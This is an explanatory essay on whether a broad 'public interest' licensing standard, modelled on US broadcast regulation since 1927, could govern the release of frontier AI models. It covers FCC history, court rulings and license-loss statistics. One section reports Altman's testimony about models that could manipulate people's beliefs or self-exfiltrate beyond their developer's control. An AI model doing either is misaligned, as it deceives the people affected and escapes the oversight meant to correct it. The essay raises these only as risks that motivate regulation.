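# Can a Broad "Public Interest" Licensing Standard Govern the Deployment of Frontier AI?

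## What a public-interest license is and why it is discussed for frontier AI

A license is government permission to do something that would otherwise be illegal, usually with conditions and an end date. An agency decides who gets a public-interest license by applying a public-interest standard, a legal test that requires it to serve the public interest without defining what that involves. Private broadcasters in the United States have needed this kind of license since 1927, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has issued it since 1934. Since 2023, senators, AI executives and former regulators have argued over whether developers should also need a license to release the most capable AI models.

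### What a license adds to other rules

In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, calls a license "an act of exclusion", meaning that nobody may do the licensed activity without one. He gives the example of English alehouses, which Parliament required to hold licenses from 1552 in order to control "abuses and disorders". The licenses therefore came with conditions, and publicans were responsible for how their customers behaved.

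The authority can also take the permission back, either by revoking the license during its term or by refusing to renew it when the term ends. "License loss" covers both. At a Senate hearing on AI in May 2023, Senator Lindsey Graham asked for an agency that issues licenses and can take them away, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. He argued that a company that could "actually be taken out of business" has a reason to do things right.

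Other kinds of rule lack one or more of these features. Registration requires a company to identify itself but doesn't let the agency refuse it. A disclosure duty requires a company to publish facts about its product but leaves the decision to release with the company. Christina Montgomery of IBM argued for disclosure at the same hearing, together with rules for the riskiest uses. Liability lets injured people sue afterwards, as the buyer of a faulty ladder can, in Graham's comparison. It deters only so far as somebody can prove who caused the harm and the company can pay for it, so it is poorly suited to harms too large for any company to pay for. Licensing lets officials act before anyone has been hurt, but they must base their decision on a forecast.

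### The radio bargain

Radio began with the first of these alternatives before it moved to real licensing. The Radio Act of 1912 used the word "license" for something close to registration. The Secretary of Commerce had to give a license to any citizen who asked, because Congress assumed the spectrum had room for everyone (Krasnow and Goodman, 1998, *The "Public Interest" Standard*). By the early 1920s, there was no longer enough room. Herbert Hoover, then the Secretary, assigned wavelengths to stations until court rulings in 1923 and 1926 undercut his authority to do so. In July 1926, the acting Attorney General told Hoover that the act gave him no general power to fix a station's hours, limit its power or put an end date on its license.

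Kahn (1984) prints that opinion in *Documents of American Broadcasting* and describes what followed. Some 200 new stations crowded onto the air, and stations switched frequencies and raised their power at will. In December President Coolidge told Congress that the service had "drifted into such chaos" that its value was in danger.

Within three months, Congress passed the *United States Radio Act of 1927* (1927), which has all the parts of a true license. It barred anyone from transmitting without a license. A license granted the use of a channel but not its ownership, and applicants had to sign away any claim to a frequency based on past use. Broadcast licenses lasted three years at most, and the new Federal Radio Commission could revoke one for false statements, for breaking its rules or for failing to operate as the license set out. The test for granting, renewing or changing a license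 was whether "public interest, convenience, or necessity would be served". The commission remarked in 1928 that the act neither defined those words nor gave an example of their use. The Communications Act of 1934, which replaced the commission with the FCC, kept the phrase and again left it undefined, according to Brotman's *Revisiting the broadcast public interest standard in communications law and regulation* (2017).

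Senator Clarence Dill, one of the 1927 act's two authors, told Newton Minow, a later FCC chairman, that the drafters had been stuck for a standard. A young lawyer on loan from the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, suggested "public interest, convenience and necessity", and Dill thought it "sounded pretty good". This account is secondhand, and nothing in the legislative record confirms it. It is consistent, though, with the history given by Krasnow and Goodman, who trace the phrase to an Illinois railroad statute of 1887 and the federal Transportation Act of 1920.

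Transport and utility law used the words more narrowly. New York required certificates of convenience and necessity for railroads by 1892, as *Certificates of Convenience and Necessity* (1929) records. In 1915 the Washington State Legislature forbade new utilities to compete with existing ones without such a certificate. According to Fleming's *Anti-Competition Regulation* (2019), the certificates were meant to curb "destructive competition" by requiring a firm to persuade regulators that it would meet unmet demand. Under the 1920 act, a railroad needed a certificate of "public convenience and necessity" to build a line but a finding of "public interest" to acquire one, as a federal appeals court opinion available from vLex notes.

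Whether two towns have enough freight for a second railroad is hard to decide, but it is a single question, and both sides can offer evidence. The radio commission inherited its wording from railroad regulation but had to decide which of several would-be broadcasters would serve listeners best, and traffic figures could not help with that.

Congress had reason to accept such loose wording, because the 1912 act had failed partly by being too specific. It set rules about wavelengths before broadcasting existed, and the acting Attorney General observed that broadcasting had been "almost entirely developed since the passage of the 1912 Act". Krasnow and Goodman read the 1927 phrase as a deliberate remedy that let the agency write new rules as conditions changed. Supporters of a broad standard for AI can cite this history, since AI also changes faster than Congress legislates.

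The phrase also expressed a bargain. Educators, unions and religious groups had feared that commercial stations would shut them out, so they wanted broadcasters treated as common carriers, obliged to sell airtime to anyone. The broadcasters wanted editorial control. Congress gave them that and exclusive use of a frequency, and in return required them to serve the public. The radio commission later wrote that a station must be run "as if owned by the public". The scarcity that justified this bargain was only partly natural. *The Public Interest Standard in Television Broadcasting*, a 1998 account by the federal Advisory Committee on Public Interest Obligations of Digital Broadcasters, calls the scarcity of access to the airwaves "a creature of Government licensure", because the law ruled out common carriage. Whatever the source of the scarcity, the government was giving broadcasters something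 valuable and could ask for something in return.

### From radio stations to frontier models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. Deploying a model means making it available to users. A company can offer the model through its own servers, or it can publish the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so that anyone with a copy can run it. An agency that revokes a license can make a company switch off a service, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Nearly all of the agency's power over an open release therefore lies in its decision before publication.

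Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, brought the licensing idea to Congress at the May 2023 hearing. When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses for two or three concrete reforms, Altman first proposed an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the license away. He also proposed safety standards, including specific tests a model must pass before deployment, and audits by independent experts, who would check the model against stated thresholds.

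Altman illustrated the purpose of such a license with models that could help create novel biological agents, manipulate people's beliefs or behavior, or "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild" (as quoted by SecurityWeek), meaning copy themselves out of their developer's control. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University who testified alongside Altman, added cyberattacks. According to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), OpenAI has since designated its Astra model as the first to reach the company's "critical" level of cyber capability, and the Trump administration reviewed the model before release under a voluntary framework.

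Altman wanted the license to apply only to models above a certain threshold. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest threshold would be the amount of computing power that goes into a model, but that he preferred one based on what the model can do, though it would be harder to define. Smaller companies, researchers and open-source developers below the threshold would work under lighter rules. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the license was meant for the much more powerful systems he expected later, and that it was not necessary for the models of 2023.

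Hirono had asked whether the witnesses had in mind something like the Federal Trade Commission or the FCC. Altman never picked one. He had described to Kennedy something closer to a license with defined tests, whose conditions are clear enough that an applicant can tell in advance whether it meets them. Marcus leaned towards the Food and Drug Administration's approach, in which a developer would make a safety case and explain why the benefits outweigh the harms. That is closer to a public-interest standard, since someone at the agency has to weigh the benefits against the harms.

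Wheeler replied in the February 2024 Brookings essay, drawing on his years at an agency that oversaw more than three million spectrum licenses. He called spectrum licensing a "blunt instrument" that protected license holders' rights better than it supervised their conduct. By his account, the duties attached to broadcast licenses eroded at the industry's request. He expected an AI license to enrich incumbents in the same way.

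He also objected that AI models are not scarce the way radio frequencies are. He compared freely available open models to pirate radio, recalling an illegal station that consisted of a laptop and a cheap transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. If anyone can run a capable model without permission, licensing a few large companies leaves most of the field unregulated.

The strength of that objection depends on the harm. Wheeler was thinking largely of fraud, discrimination and fake video, and small models are good enough for those. The objection is weaker against a license aimed at biological weapons or self-replication, as long as only the largest models are capable of them. Once smaller open models can do the same, the pirate problem applies fully to these harms too. Wheeler's first-hand account of spectrum licensing deserves weight, but those licenses gave their holders a valuable exclusive channel.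 An AI license would only lift a prohibition, unless the agency limited how many companies could hold one or made the process so expensive that few applied.

Wheeler called the proposal "two-thirds of the right idea" and would keep the standards and the dedicated agency but drop the license. The standards should bind every AI provider and address effects, in the way the FCC tests any device that emits a radio signal, such as a Tickle Me Elmo doll, without dictating its design. Yet the essay closes by asking for "broad public interest responsibilities", and dropping the license does not settle what that duty means. Brotman records that Wheeler told *Variety* in his last week as chairman that the public interest was "a pretty malleable concept".

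Altman moved away from his own proposal. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, he said that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for the American lead in AI. GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'* contrasts this with his "number one" recommendation two years earlier. According to Coconote's machine transcript, he was answering a leading question about a European-style "heavy-handed prior approval" process, so his answer alone might have left room for a lighter license. He left less room in June 2026, when he urged lawmakers to fund more testing but not to require approval before a model's release, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*. He has since called the voluntary review of Astra a "productive process", but praise for a review that a developer can decline is weak evidence of how the developer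 would behave under an agency that could block a release.

### What a broad standard would have to change

A public-interest license for AI should be judged by what it would make developers do that they would not do anyway. In 2023 Altman testified that OpenAI had spent well over six months after training GPT-4 looking for harms and deciding what standard the model had to meet before release. No law required this. A license that demanded six months of safety work would not have changed GPT-4, though it might have affected a rival that moved faster, and an agency would be wrong to credit the license for OpenAI's work.

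Safety leverage is the degree to which the threat of a sanction makes a developer take safety measures it would otherwise skip. Oversight is symbolic when a regulator has formal powers but developers act no more safely because of them. The wording of a statute does not show whether it will produce safety leverage or symbolic oversight.

A vague licensing standard can still be a strong one. A standard is vague if applicants can't easily predict the agency's decision, and weak if the agency can or will do little to those who fall short. Under the Radio Act of 1927, breaking a precise commission rule carried a fine of at most $500 per offense, but an owner who failed to meet the vague standard of serving the "public interest, convenience, or necessity" could lose the station. In a 1943 decision available from Justia, the Supreme Court held that this standard was not too indefinite to be constitutional.

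An AI agency could therefore misuse an undefined power in several ways. It might use the power too little, approving every model because nothing in the law obliges it to refuse and each refusal invites a lawsuit. It might use it too much, blocking a useful model because nobody can prove it harmless and the law sets no test for the developer to pass. Or it might use it for the wrong purpose, delaying a release because officials dislike the model's answers about politics and citing the public interest as the reason. In that last case, even a very strong threat to withhold approval could do nothing for safety, because developers would spend time on what they expected officials to care about, such as political tone, instead of testing whether the model can help someone make a pathogen.

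## How the FCC and the courts gave meaning to "public interest"

The radio industry tried and failed to define the public interest before Congress put the phrase into law. Krasnow and Goodman report that in 1925, at the last of Herbert Hoover's four national conferences with broadcasters, the delegates agreed that stations should serve the public interest but deadlocked over what that meant. The 1927 act left the definition to the Federal Radio Commission, which, according to Brotman, never produced a coherent one in its seven years. The commission ruled on particular stations, and its reasons for keeping some open and closing others gave the standard its first content.

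### One station at a time

In 1928 the commission explained that the public interest test was comparative. Even if every station gave listeners something, those that gave least had to make way for those that gave most. The commission went further in 1929 in *Great Lakes Broadcasting*, a decision about three Chicago-area stations that wanted to change their technical facilities. It wrote that a station should serve "all substantial groups among the listening public" with a well-rounded mix of music, religion, education, news, weather, market reports and discussion of public questions, and that there was no room for "propaganda stations". The commission would look at past programs when a license came up for renewal. If two stations wanted the same frequency, the one with the longer continuous record would have the advantage unless the other's programs were substantially better.

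Station owners could learn from *Great Lakes* which programs the commission favored, but not how much religious programming or how many market reports they needed to keep their licenses. Two refusals soon showed what could lead an owner to lose a license; Kahn reprints both court opinions. John Brinkley, a Kansas doctor, used his station KFKB to prescribe his own remedies to listeners who had written in with their symptoms. When the commission refused to renew his license, he argued that it was punishing him for his broadcasts, in violation of the Radio Act's ban on censorship. The federal appeals court in Washington disagreed in 1931. It said that because frequencies were scarce, the commission could consider the "character and quality of the service", and that a station "should not be a mere adjunct of a particular business".

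In 1932 the same court upheld the closing of KGEF, the Los Angeles station of Trinity Methodist Church. The church's pastor, Robert Shuler, had used the station to attack judges, politicians and other faiths. The commission had found that the broadcasts obstructed the administration of justice, offended the religious feelings of thousands and "inspired political distrust and civic discord".

The two decisions rest on the same legal ground, but other station owners could learn much less from the Shuler case. The commission could have turned the Brinkley case into a one-sentence rule that no doctor may treat patients by radio. Nobody could draw such a clear rule from the Shuler case, because much ordinary political argument also inspires distrust and discord. Owners had to guess what was allowed, and the safest course was to avoid controversy.

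Max Paglin, a former FCC general counsel whom Brotman quotes, wrote that in its first decade the FCC stopped even this review of programs at renewal. It approved applications in groups, "essentially rubberstamping" the recommendations of its engineers, lawyers and accountants.

### Why the Supreme Court let the phrase stand

The Supreme Court upheld the "public interest" standard in *Nelson Brothers* (1933). The radio commission had closed two Chicago stations and given their frequency to a station in Gary, Indiana, because Illinois had more than its quota of stations and Indiana had less. The owners protested that they had provided good service. The Court ruled that the commission could do this as long as it did not act "arbitrarily or capriciously", according to the opinion as printed in NAB Reports. It also denied that the standard was "so indefinite as to confer an unlimited power", because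 the a standard was limited by its context, including the nature of radio, the reasonable demands of the people in each state and the services that the stations gave.

In January 1940, in *Pottsville Broadcasting*, the Court called the standard "a supple instrument for the exercise of discretion". Two months later, in *Sanders Brothers*, it seemed to take a narrower view of the FCC's power. An existing station had objected that a newcomer would take its advertisers. The Court said that the FCC did not have to protect stations from competition and had no supervisory control over their programs, business management or policy. But it also called a station's ability to give "the best practicable service to the community" an important element of the public interest, and the FCC (2026) still cites the case for that point.

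The Supreme Court settled the matter in the FCC's favor in *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943), upholding rules that restricted the networks' contracts with local stations. The networks had argued that the agency was a kind of traffic policeman, there only to stop stations from interfering with one another. The Court replied that Congress had also given it "the burden of determining the composition of that traffic". The Court equated the public interest with listeners' interest in "the larger and more effective use of radio" and held that the scarcity of frequencies justified the regulation.

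*Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969) applied the same reasoning to program content. A Pennsylvania radio station had aired an attack on the writer Fred Cook, and the FCC ordered it to give Cook free time to reply. The Court unanimously upheld the order. It said "the right of the viewers and listeners, not the right of the broadcasters" mattered most.

After these rulings, a broadcaster could rarely win by arguing that the FCC had misjudged the public interest. The appeals court said in 1956 that the standard did not lend itself to a "precise or comprehensive definition". Brotman draws on a 1983 analysis by Robert Pacholski that divides a court's review into three steps. Judges first ask whether the law allows the FCC to consider a given factor, and they can be fairly strict about this. They then check how the FCC resolved disputed facts. Finally, they review how it balanced the factors,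 and intervene only if the result is arbitrary. In 1953 the Supreme Court corrected the FCC, holding that more competition does not by itself serve the public interest. But if the FCC had considered both competition and local service and given one more weight, a court would have had little basis to intervene.

### Attempts to write the standard down

The courts left the FCC largely free to specify what it wanted from stations, and it tried to do so several times over four decades.

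The FCC first tried to define the public interest under the 1934 act in March 1946, as network entertainment crowded out other programs. Its report, which broadcasters called the Blue Book, listed what the commission would look for when renewing licenses: live local programs, public affairs, restraint in advertising, and "sustaining" programs, which had no sponsor and so left room for experiments and small audiences. The report had no legal force, and the commission never formally adopted or rejected it. According to the Advisory Committee on Public Interest Obligations of Digital Broadcasters, many people admired its goals but thought that government should not dictate programs. The industry's trade group, the National Association of Broadcasters, responded with a stronger voluntary code in 1948.

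The fairness doctrine, which the FCC set out in a 1949 report, had more force. The same report reversed the FCC's position on editorials. In 1941 the FCC had told broadcasters that they could not use their stations to advocate their own causes. The 1949 report let them do so if they treated other views fairly. By 1960, although the wording of the statute had not changed since 1941, the FCC was listing editorials among the elements "usually necessary to the public interest".

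Under the fairness doctrine, a station had to cover controversial issues of public importance and give contrasting views a reasonable chance to be heard. The FCC enforced the doctrine in response to complaints and could order a station to provide airtime, as it did for Cook. In 1967 the FCC applied it to cigarette advertising, which few owners had foreseen, and stations that carried the advertisements also had to broadcast the case against smoking. The FCC gave up the doctrine in 1987 after concluding that it discouraged stations from covering controversy and violated their First Amendment rights.

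The most detailed attempt to define the public interest followed the scandals of the late 1950s over rigged quiz shows and payola, the bribes that record companies paid for airplay. After 19 days of hearings with more than 90 witnesses, the FCC issued a programming statement in 1960 that listed 14 elements of good service, ranging from children's, religious and farm programs to sports and "service to minority groups". The commission insisted that the list was not "a rigid mold or fixed formula". It put more weight on a procedure that required each station to find out what its community needed and plan its programs accordingly.

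This procedure became known as ascertainment, and the FCC enforced it. One company applied for an FM station in Elizabeth, New Jersey, without asking anyone there what they wanted to hear. The FCC turned it down even though there was no competing applicant, and in 1962 the appeals court upheld the refusal. By 1976 the FCC had published a primer on how stations seeking renewal should interview community leaders and survey the general public. It had also adopted guidelines for minimum amounts of news, public affairs and other non-entertainment programs. Both were much closer to defined tests than the 1960 list, since a station could check its own compliance before it filed. But they measured effort and hours, so a station could satisfy both and still serve its community badly.

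Clearer requirements also gave the industry something specific to oppose. In the early 1960s the FCC proposed to enforce the limits on advertising time in the National Association of Broadcasters' own code. Newton Minow, who had assembled the majority for the proposal as FCC chairman, recalls in the foreword to Krasnow (1973), *The Politics of Broadcast Regulation*, that the industry "besieged" his successor and that the House of Representatives quickly made its opposition clear.

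In the 1980s a new set of commissioners removed most of these obligations. The FCC ended ascertainment for radio in 1981 and for television in 1984. It also dropped the program logs, the advertising limits and the minimum amounts of public affairs programming, and it cut the renewal application to the size of a postcard. Cable had begun to compete with broadcasting, and the commissioners argued that competition would serve the public's needs. They also called the rules too vague to enforce properly and a threat to free speech.

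The second reason is odd, because the ascertainment primer was one of the least vague things the FCC ever wrote about the public interest. Removing the detail left the statutory phrase, which was the vaguest part. Chamberlin, in *Lessons in Regulating Information Flow*, called the FCC's record of interpreting that phrase "weak" while the rules were still being dropped. The agency also proposed deleting "convenience" and "necessity" from the phrase as "superfluous", but Congress did not change it.

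The programming obligations that survived were mainly reporting duties. Stations must still post lists of the community issues they covered and the programs that covered them. In May 2026 the FCC had to remind stations that a one-word entry does not count as the "brief description" its rules require.

### When a standard is cheaper than a rule

Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) offers a theory of when such a loose command is worth having. It distinguishes rules from standards by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, as with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, while an official or a judge gives content to a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", when applying it afterwards. This distinction doesn't depend on how complicated the law is. The FCC's survey instructions were complicated but still worked as a rule, because stations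 could read them in advance.

A rule costs more to write than a standard because lawmakers must study the problem first. But it costs less to apply, because under a standard the people subject to the law, and later the officials, must each work out what it means for the case at hand. Suppose a rule costs *F* more to write and saves *s* each time somebody applies the law. Over *n* occasions, the rule is cheaper if *n* × *s* is greater than *F*. If *F* is $2 million and *s* is $500, the rule pays for itself after 4,000 occasions. A standard is therefore cheaper when cases are rare. It also works well when cases vary a lot, because a rule that covered every variation would be expensive to write, and a cheap one would get many of them wrong. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to comply with the law when they can cheaply find out beforehand what it requires.

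On this account, Congress reasonably chose a broad standard in 1927, because a detailed code would soon have gone out of date, as the 1912 act had. By the 1970s the case for rules was stronger, because thousands of stations came up for renewal every three years and the FCC faced the same questions each time about news, local programs and advertising. The FCC moved towards rules before it changed course.

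A standard can also come to work much like a rule without new legislation, if the agency decides similar cases alike and people can rely on its precedents. But in 1959 the economist Ronald Coase wrote that the phrase "public interest" "lacks any definite meaning" and that the FCC's inconsistent decisions had kept it from acquiring one (quoted in R Street Institute's *It’s Time for Congress To End the FCC’s Escalating War*).

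Because the FCC was regulating speech, it had a legal reason to keep its standard vague even where Kaplow's cost analysis would favor a clear rule. A rule that set aside a tenth of the broadcast day for news would be easy to follow, but it would look like the government was choosing programs. A vague standard let the agency influence programs without putting its preferences in writing.

A few companies release a few frontier AI models a year, and the models differ, which is one reason to prefer a broad standard to detailed rules. But developers must decide how much safety testing to do months before release, and a standard that the agency defines only when it rules on the application comes too late to guide them. Some questions also recur with every model, such as whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. An agency could write rules for those questions and keep a standard for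 unforeseen dangers.

### Flexibility or a blank check

Defenders of the broadcast standard say it has lasted because it is broad. Minow wrote that without a commitment to the public interest, government action on communications "would be without meaning". Harold Feld of the advocacy group Public Knowledge gave a more conditional defense in a debate that the Technology Policy Institute published as *The FCC's Public Interest Standard* (2025). He called the standard flexible and "ideally bounded" by the rest of the statute, by precedent and by the commission's independence, but he thought that those limits no longer held and that the current FCC had hijacked the concept. His defense of the standard therefore depends on those limits, and a new AI agency would start with no precedents and perhaps without much independence.

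Some praise for the standard comes from the regulated industry. Krasnow and Goodman found its "genius" in its "breadth and flexibility" and argued in the same passage against adding to broadcasters' duties when television went digital. Goodman was then a vice president of the National Association of Broadcasters. A flexible standard lets regulators reduce duties as easily as add them, and for much of the standard's history the industry had little reason to want it replaced.

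Critics say that the standard's breadth lets each commission choose its own criteria. Judge Henry Friendly of the federal appeals court in New York complained of an "arbitrary set of criteria" that suited the case at hand, as Brotman reports. Thomas Hazlett, an economist at Clemson University and former chief economist of the FCC, argued in the debate with Feld that the public interest test "is not a standard" but permission for regulators to act as they saw fit. He cited a 1938 book by Senator Clarence Dill, co-author of the 1927 act, for the view that Congress had wanted the loosest wording the courts would accept. Hazlett would have replaced the test with a consumer welfare standard, which he admitted was imperfect too.

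Feld's best reply was that officials can pressure companies without a "public interest" standard. His example was the Federal Trade Commission, which has no such standard but used its review of a merger between two advertising groups, Omnicom and IPG, to obtain a promise about where they would place advertisements. That is a fair point about pressure in general, but it does not answer Friendly's complaint about the FCC's formal decisions.

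Both sides describe the same history of changing criteria, so the useful evidence is what caused the changes. Changes that followed developments in broadcasting would support the defenders. The deregulation of the 1980s fits both accounts, since cable was growing and the commissioners were new. The reversal on editorials between 1941 and 1949 is harder to explain by technology. Both political camps have also used the standard. In 1961, Minow used it to warn stations whose programs he found dull that renewal would no longer be automatic. Suhr, in *In Defense of the FCC’s Goal of Viewpoint Diversity*, cites that warning to defend the present chairman, Brendan Carr, who has used the standard against what he regards as biased news and late-night comedy. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Congress needs to curtail the FCC’s public interest authority* cites the same warning as a reason to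 take the power away from both camps.

Critics disagree about the remedy. May (2001), in *The Public Interest Standard*, urged Congress to give the FCC more specific guidance. The Competitive Enterprise Institute would either abolish the public interest obligation or treat any station that uses its frequency as having met it, which would have nearly the same effect.

Part of the standard has become specific. *Finding the Angel of the Public Interest* (Trusty, 2026), a speech by a sitting FCC commissioner, lists duties that statutes and rules now spell out, including closed captions, emergency alerts, equal opportunities for political candidates and limits on advertising in children's programs. A station can know in advance whether it complies with most of these. Yet Trusty also preferred "trust but verify" over "uncritical faith in bright-line rules". The speech's title refers to a 1998 joke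 by an earlier commissioner, Michael Powell, who said he had hoped an angel would come and explain the public interest to him, but none had.

### Whether the duty binds stations or only the agency

After almost a century, lawyers still disagree about who has to serve the public interest. In November 2025 the FCC stated that both the Communications Act and their license terms require broadcasters to serve it. According to Newsday, FCC Chairman Brendan Carr calls the exchange of free airwaves for service a "deal with the American people". Who has this duty matters because in April 2026 the FCC ordered ABC's owner to file early to renew all its station licenses.

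The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, argues in its *Comments to the FCC Regarding Empowering Local Broadcast TV Stations* that the FCC has misread the law. Under section 307 of the act, the commission "shall grant" a license if the public interest "will be served thereby". ITIF reads this to mean that the grant itself must serve the public, so the duty falls on the agency and ends once it has issued the license. It argues that an applicant cannot owe a licensee's duties before it has a license. ITIF adds that since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so the FCC's long practice of treating the duty as the broadcaster's would not justify its reading.

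In *The FCC Has No Mandate to Police Speech in the 'Public Interest'*, Kane, who directs spectrum policy at ITIF, quotes a 2025 Supreme Court opinion that "public interest" in a regulatory statute takes its meaning from the statute's purposes and does not mean "the general public welfare." He concludes that the FCC may manage frequencies but not judge broadcasts, because the phrase cannot be both broad enough to cover content and narrow enough to be constitutional. Kane also relies on *Nelson Brothers*, but he reads it too narrowly. The Court in that case included the services stations provided in the context used to interpret the phrase, and a station's service consists largely of its programs.

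The FCC answered in its May 2026 notice with an argument that does not depend on section 307. Under section 309(k), which governs renewal, the commission must grant an application if, among other things, "the station has served the public interest, convenience, and necessity" during its last term. This wording plainly requires the station itself to serve the public interest. The notice also quotes a 1983 appeals court opinion in which the court said that broadcasters took on "enforceable public obligations" in return for their frequencies.

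ITIF is probably right about section 307, but section 309(k) makes its broader claim hard to defend. The FCC's position also has a gap, because section 309(k) sets a condition for renewal, not a duty the agency can enforce at any time during an eight-year term. The provision the notice cites for fines punishes violations of the act or of FCC rules, and a station that has broken neither could reasonably ask what it violated. The safest reading is that stations must have served the public interest by the time they seek renewal, though no statute specifies in advance what will count.

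## How often broadcasters lost their licenses

The FCC has almost always renewed broadcasters' licenses. From mid-1961 to mid-1972 it decided nearly 30,000 renewal applications and ordered the loss of 46 licenses. Those numbers alone don't show whether stations behaved well because they feared losing their licenses or the FCC let bad stations keep theirs.

### From application to appeal

*Selected FCC Regulatory Policies* (1979), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, describes how renewal worked when licenses lasted three years. A station applied four months before its license expired. Expiration dates were staggered by state, so the FCC had about 3,000 applications to process each year.

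Outsiders could then file a petition to deny, a formal request that the FCC refuse the renewal. Until 1966, the FCC accepted these only from businesses that would suffer signal interference or economic loss. That year, in a case about the Mississippi television station WLBT, an appeals court opened the process to listeners. A petition had to allege specific facts, and someone with personal knowledge had to swear to them. The FCC's renewal staff handled about three petitions and informal objections a year from 1967 to 1969 and about 56 a year from 1970 to 1977.

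Meanwhile the staff checked the application. Some findings, such as a foreign citizen on the company's board, ruled out renewal. Others only raised questions. For example, an AM radio station that planned to give less than 8 percent of its time to news and other non-entertainment programs had to justify its plan. In a 1969 account in *Issues in Regulation*, a Broadcast Education Association collection, an FCC administrator said his staff read every word stations wrote about their communities' needs. A round of renewals might leave 40 to 60 problem cases. The staff sent those stations form letters, most of the stations did another survey, and the staff then renewed their licenses on time.

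The commissioners saw only the cases that raised serious policy questions or might call for a penalty. They could renew the license or order a hearing, and the law required a hearing if there was a "substantial and material" question of fact. In 1972 an appeals court agreed with the FCC that a petition against WMAL-TV in Washington was too general to require a hearing.

A hearing worked much like a civil trial. An administrative law judge, called a hearing examiner until the 1970s, heard sworn witnesses and wrote a decision, which the commissioners could adopt or reverse. The station normally had to prove that it deserved renewal, but in a revocation case the FCC had to prove its charges. The loser could appeal to the federal courts.

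The case of KAYE, a station in Puyallup, Washington, went through most of these steps. The Anti-Defamation League and local groups petitioned against its renewal, and other listeners complained of personal attacks on the air. The FCC ordered a hearing in July 1970, and the examiner recommended in June 1971 that it refuse the renewal. The commissioners heard arguments in April 1972 and sent the case back to the examiner. That December the examiner dismissed the station's application because the owner had failed to pursue it, and the owner appealed again.

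### What changed in 1996

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 raised the maximum license term to eight years and ended "comparative renewal" (Broadcast Law Blog, 2016). Under comparative renewal, a rival could apply for a station's license when it expired, and the FCC held a hearing to choose between the two.

Section 309(k), which the 1996 act added to the Communications Act, directs the FCC to judge a station on its own record. The FCC must renew a station's license if the station has served the public interest, has committed no serious violations of the Communications Act or FCC rules, and has committed no other violations that together amount to a pattern of abuse. If a station falls short, the FCC can still renew its license with conditions or for a shorter term. It can refuse renewal only after offering a hearing and finding that no mitigating factors justify a lighter penalty. Only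 after refusing can it consider other applicants for the license.

Two of the three conditions concern broken rules, which brings renewal closer to a defined test. With the longer term, the FCC also makes fewer renewal decisions. A station that broadcasts for 24 years comes up for renewal eight times on three-year terms but three times on eight-year terms. The FCC can demand an early renewal application, as it did from ABC's owner in April 2026, but it has to single out a station to do so.

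### Counting the losses

The most detailed list of license losses is in a briefing book that the White House's Office of Telecommunications Policy (1973) prepared to support a bill that would protect stations at license renewal. The list includes 84 stations from 1934 to 1972, with dates and alleged grounds. The first 78 entries appear to reproduce a table covering 1934 to 1969 that John Abel, Charles Clift and Fredric Weiss published in the *Journal of Broadcasting* in 1970.

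The list includes more than working stations that the FCC shut down. Some companies had permission to build a station but never finished it, and some owners had already abandoned theirs. The FCC later let three of the owners transfer their licenses. Six entries are Arizona stations that lost their licenses in one decision in February 1962. The list also leaves out WXUR in Media, Pennsylvania, whose license the FCC refused to renew in 1970.

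According to a 1979 GAO report, the FCC had revoked 31 commercial licenses and refused to renew 77 since 1934, for a total of 108.

Writers on broadcasting often give a higher figure, 142 losses from 1934 to 1978. Since 78 licenses had been lost by the end of 1969, that would require 64 more losses in nine years, which is possible if the count includes public stations and unfinished ones. *Broadcast Law and Regulation* (Bittner, 1982) reports that the FCC refused to renew the licenses of an entire state's educational television commission because the commission had neglected black viewers. A count of commercial licenses would miss all of those stations. For commercial broadcasting, the figure to use is 108, and the total of 142 can't be a count of the same thing.

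Both totals also leave out the period before 1934, when the Federal Radio Commission was harsher. In one week in the autumn of 1931, it refused to renew four stations' licenses, according to Broadcasters' News Bulletin (1931).

For recent decades, individual cases are easier to find than totals. RBR's *How To Lose Your Station's FCC License* describes several, including a television station in Albany, Georgia, whose license the FCC revoked after a court convicted the owner of laundering drug money. Such cases show that the FCC still used the power, but not how often. The rates below all come from the period when licenses lasted three years.

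### The loss rate

The briefing book also reports how many renewals the FCC handled each year, which total 29,901 for fiscal years 1962 to 1972 (July 1961 to June 1972). The list has 46 losses ordered in that period, or about one for every 650 renewals. Adding WXUR, which is missing from the list, barely changes this rate.

The numerator of 46 is too high because it includes revocations as well as refusals to renew. Only about 30 were refusals, or about one in every 1,000 decisions. The rate was higher in the mid-1970s. GAO counted 23 refusals in fiscal 1975 to 1977, when the FCC was reviewing about 3,000 applications a year.

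| Period and type of loss | Losses | Renewals decided | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 1962–72, all losses | 46 | 29,901 | 0.15% |
| Fiscal 1962–72, refusals to renew | about 30 | 29,901 | 0.10% |
| Fiscal 1975–77, refusals to renew | 23 | about 9,000 | 0.26% |

At a rate of 0.15 percent per renewal, a station that went through eight renewals over 24 years had a little over a 1 percent chance of losing its license.

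A station was much more likely to lose its license if its renewal application went to a hearing. In fiscal 1962 to 1972, the FCC ordered hearings on 143 renewal applications, about one in 210. There were some 30 refusals, or roughly one for every five hearings. The comparison is loose because a hearing ordered in one year might not produce a decision until several years later.

### What stations did to lose them

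The table below counts the grounds given for the first 78 losses on the Office of Telecommunications Policy list. Many entries give more than one ground, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent.

| Ground | Entries (of 78) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lying to the FCC | 39 | 50% |
| Transferring control of the station without permission | 28 | 36% |
| Technical violations | 27 | 35% |
| Something the station broadcast | 8 | 10% |
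| Lack of money | 6 | 8% |

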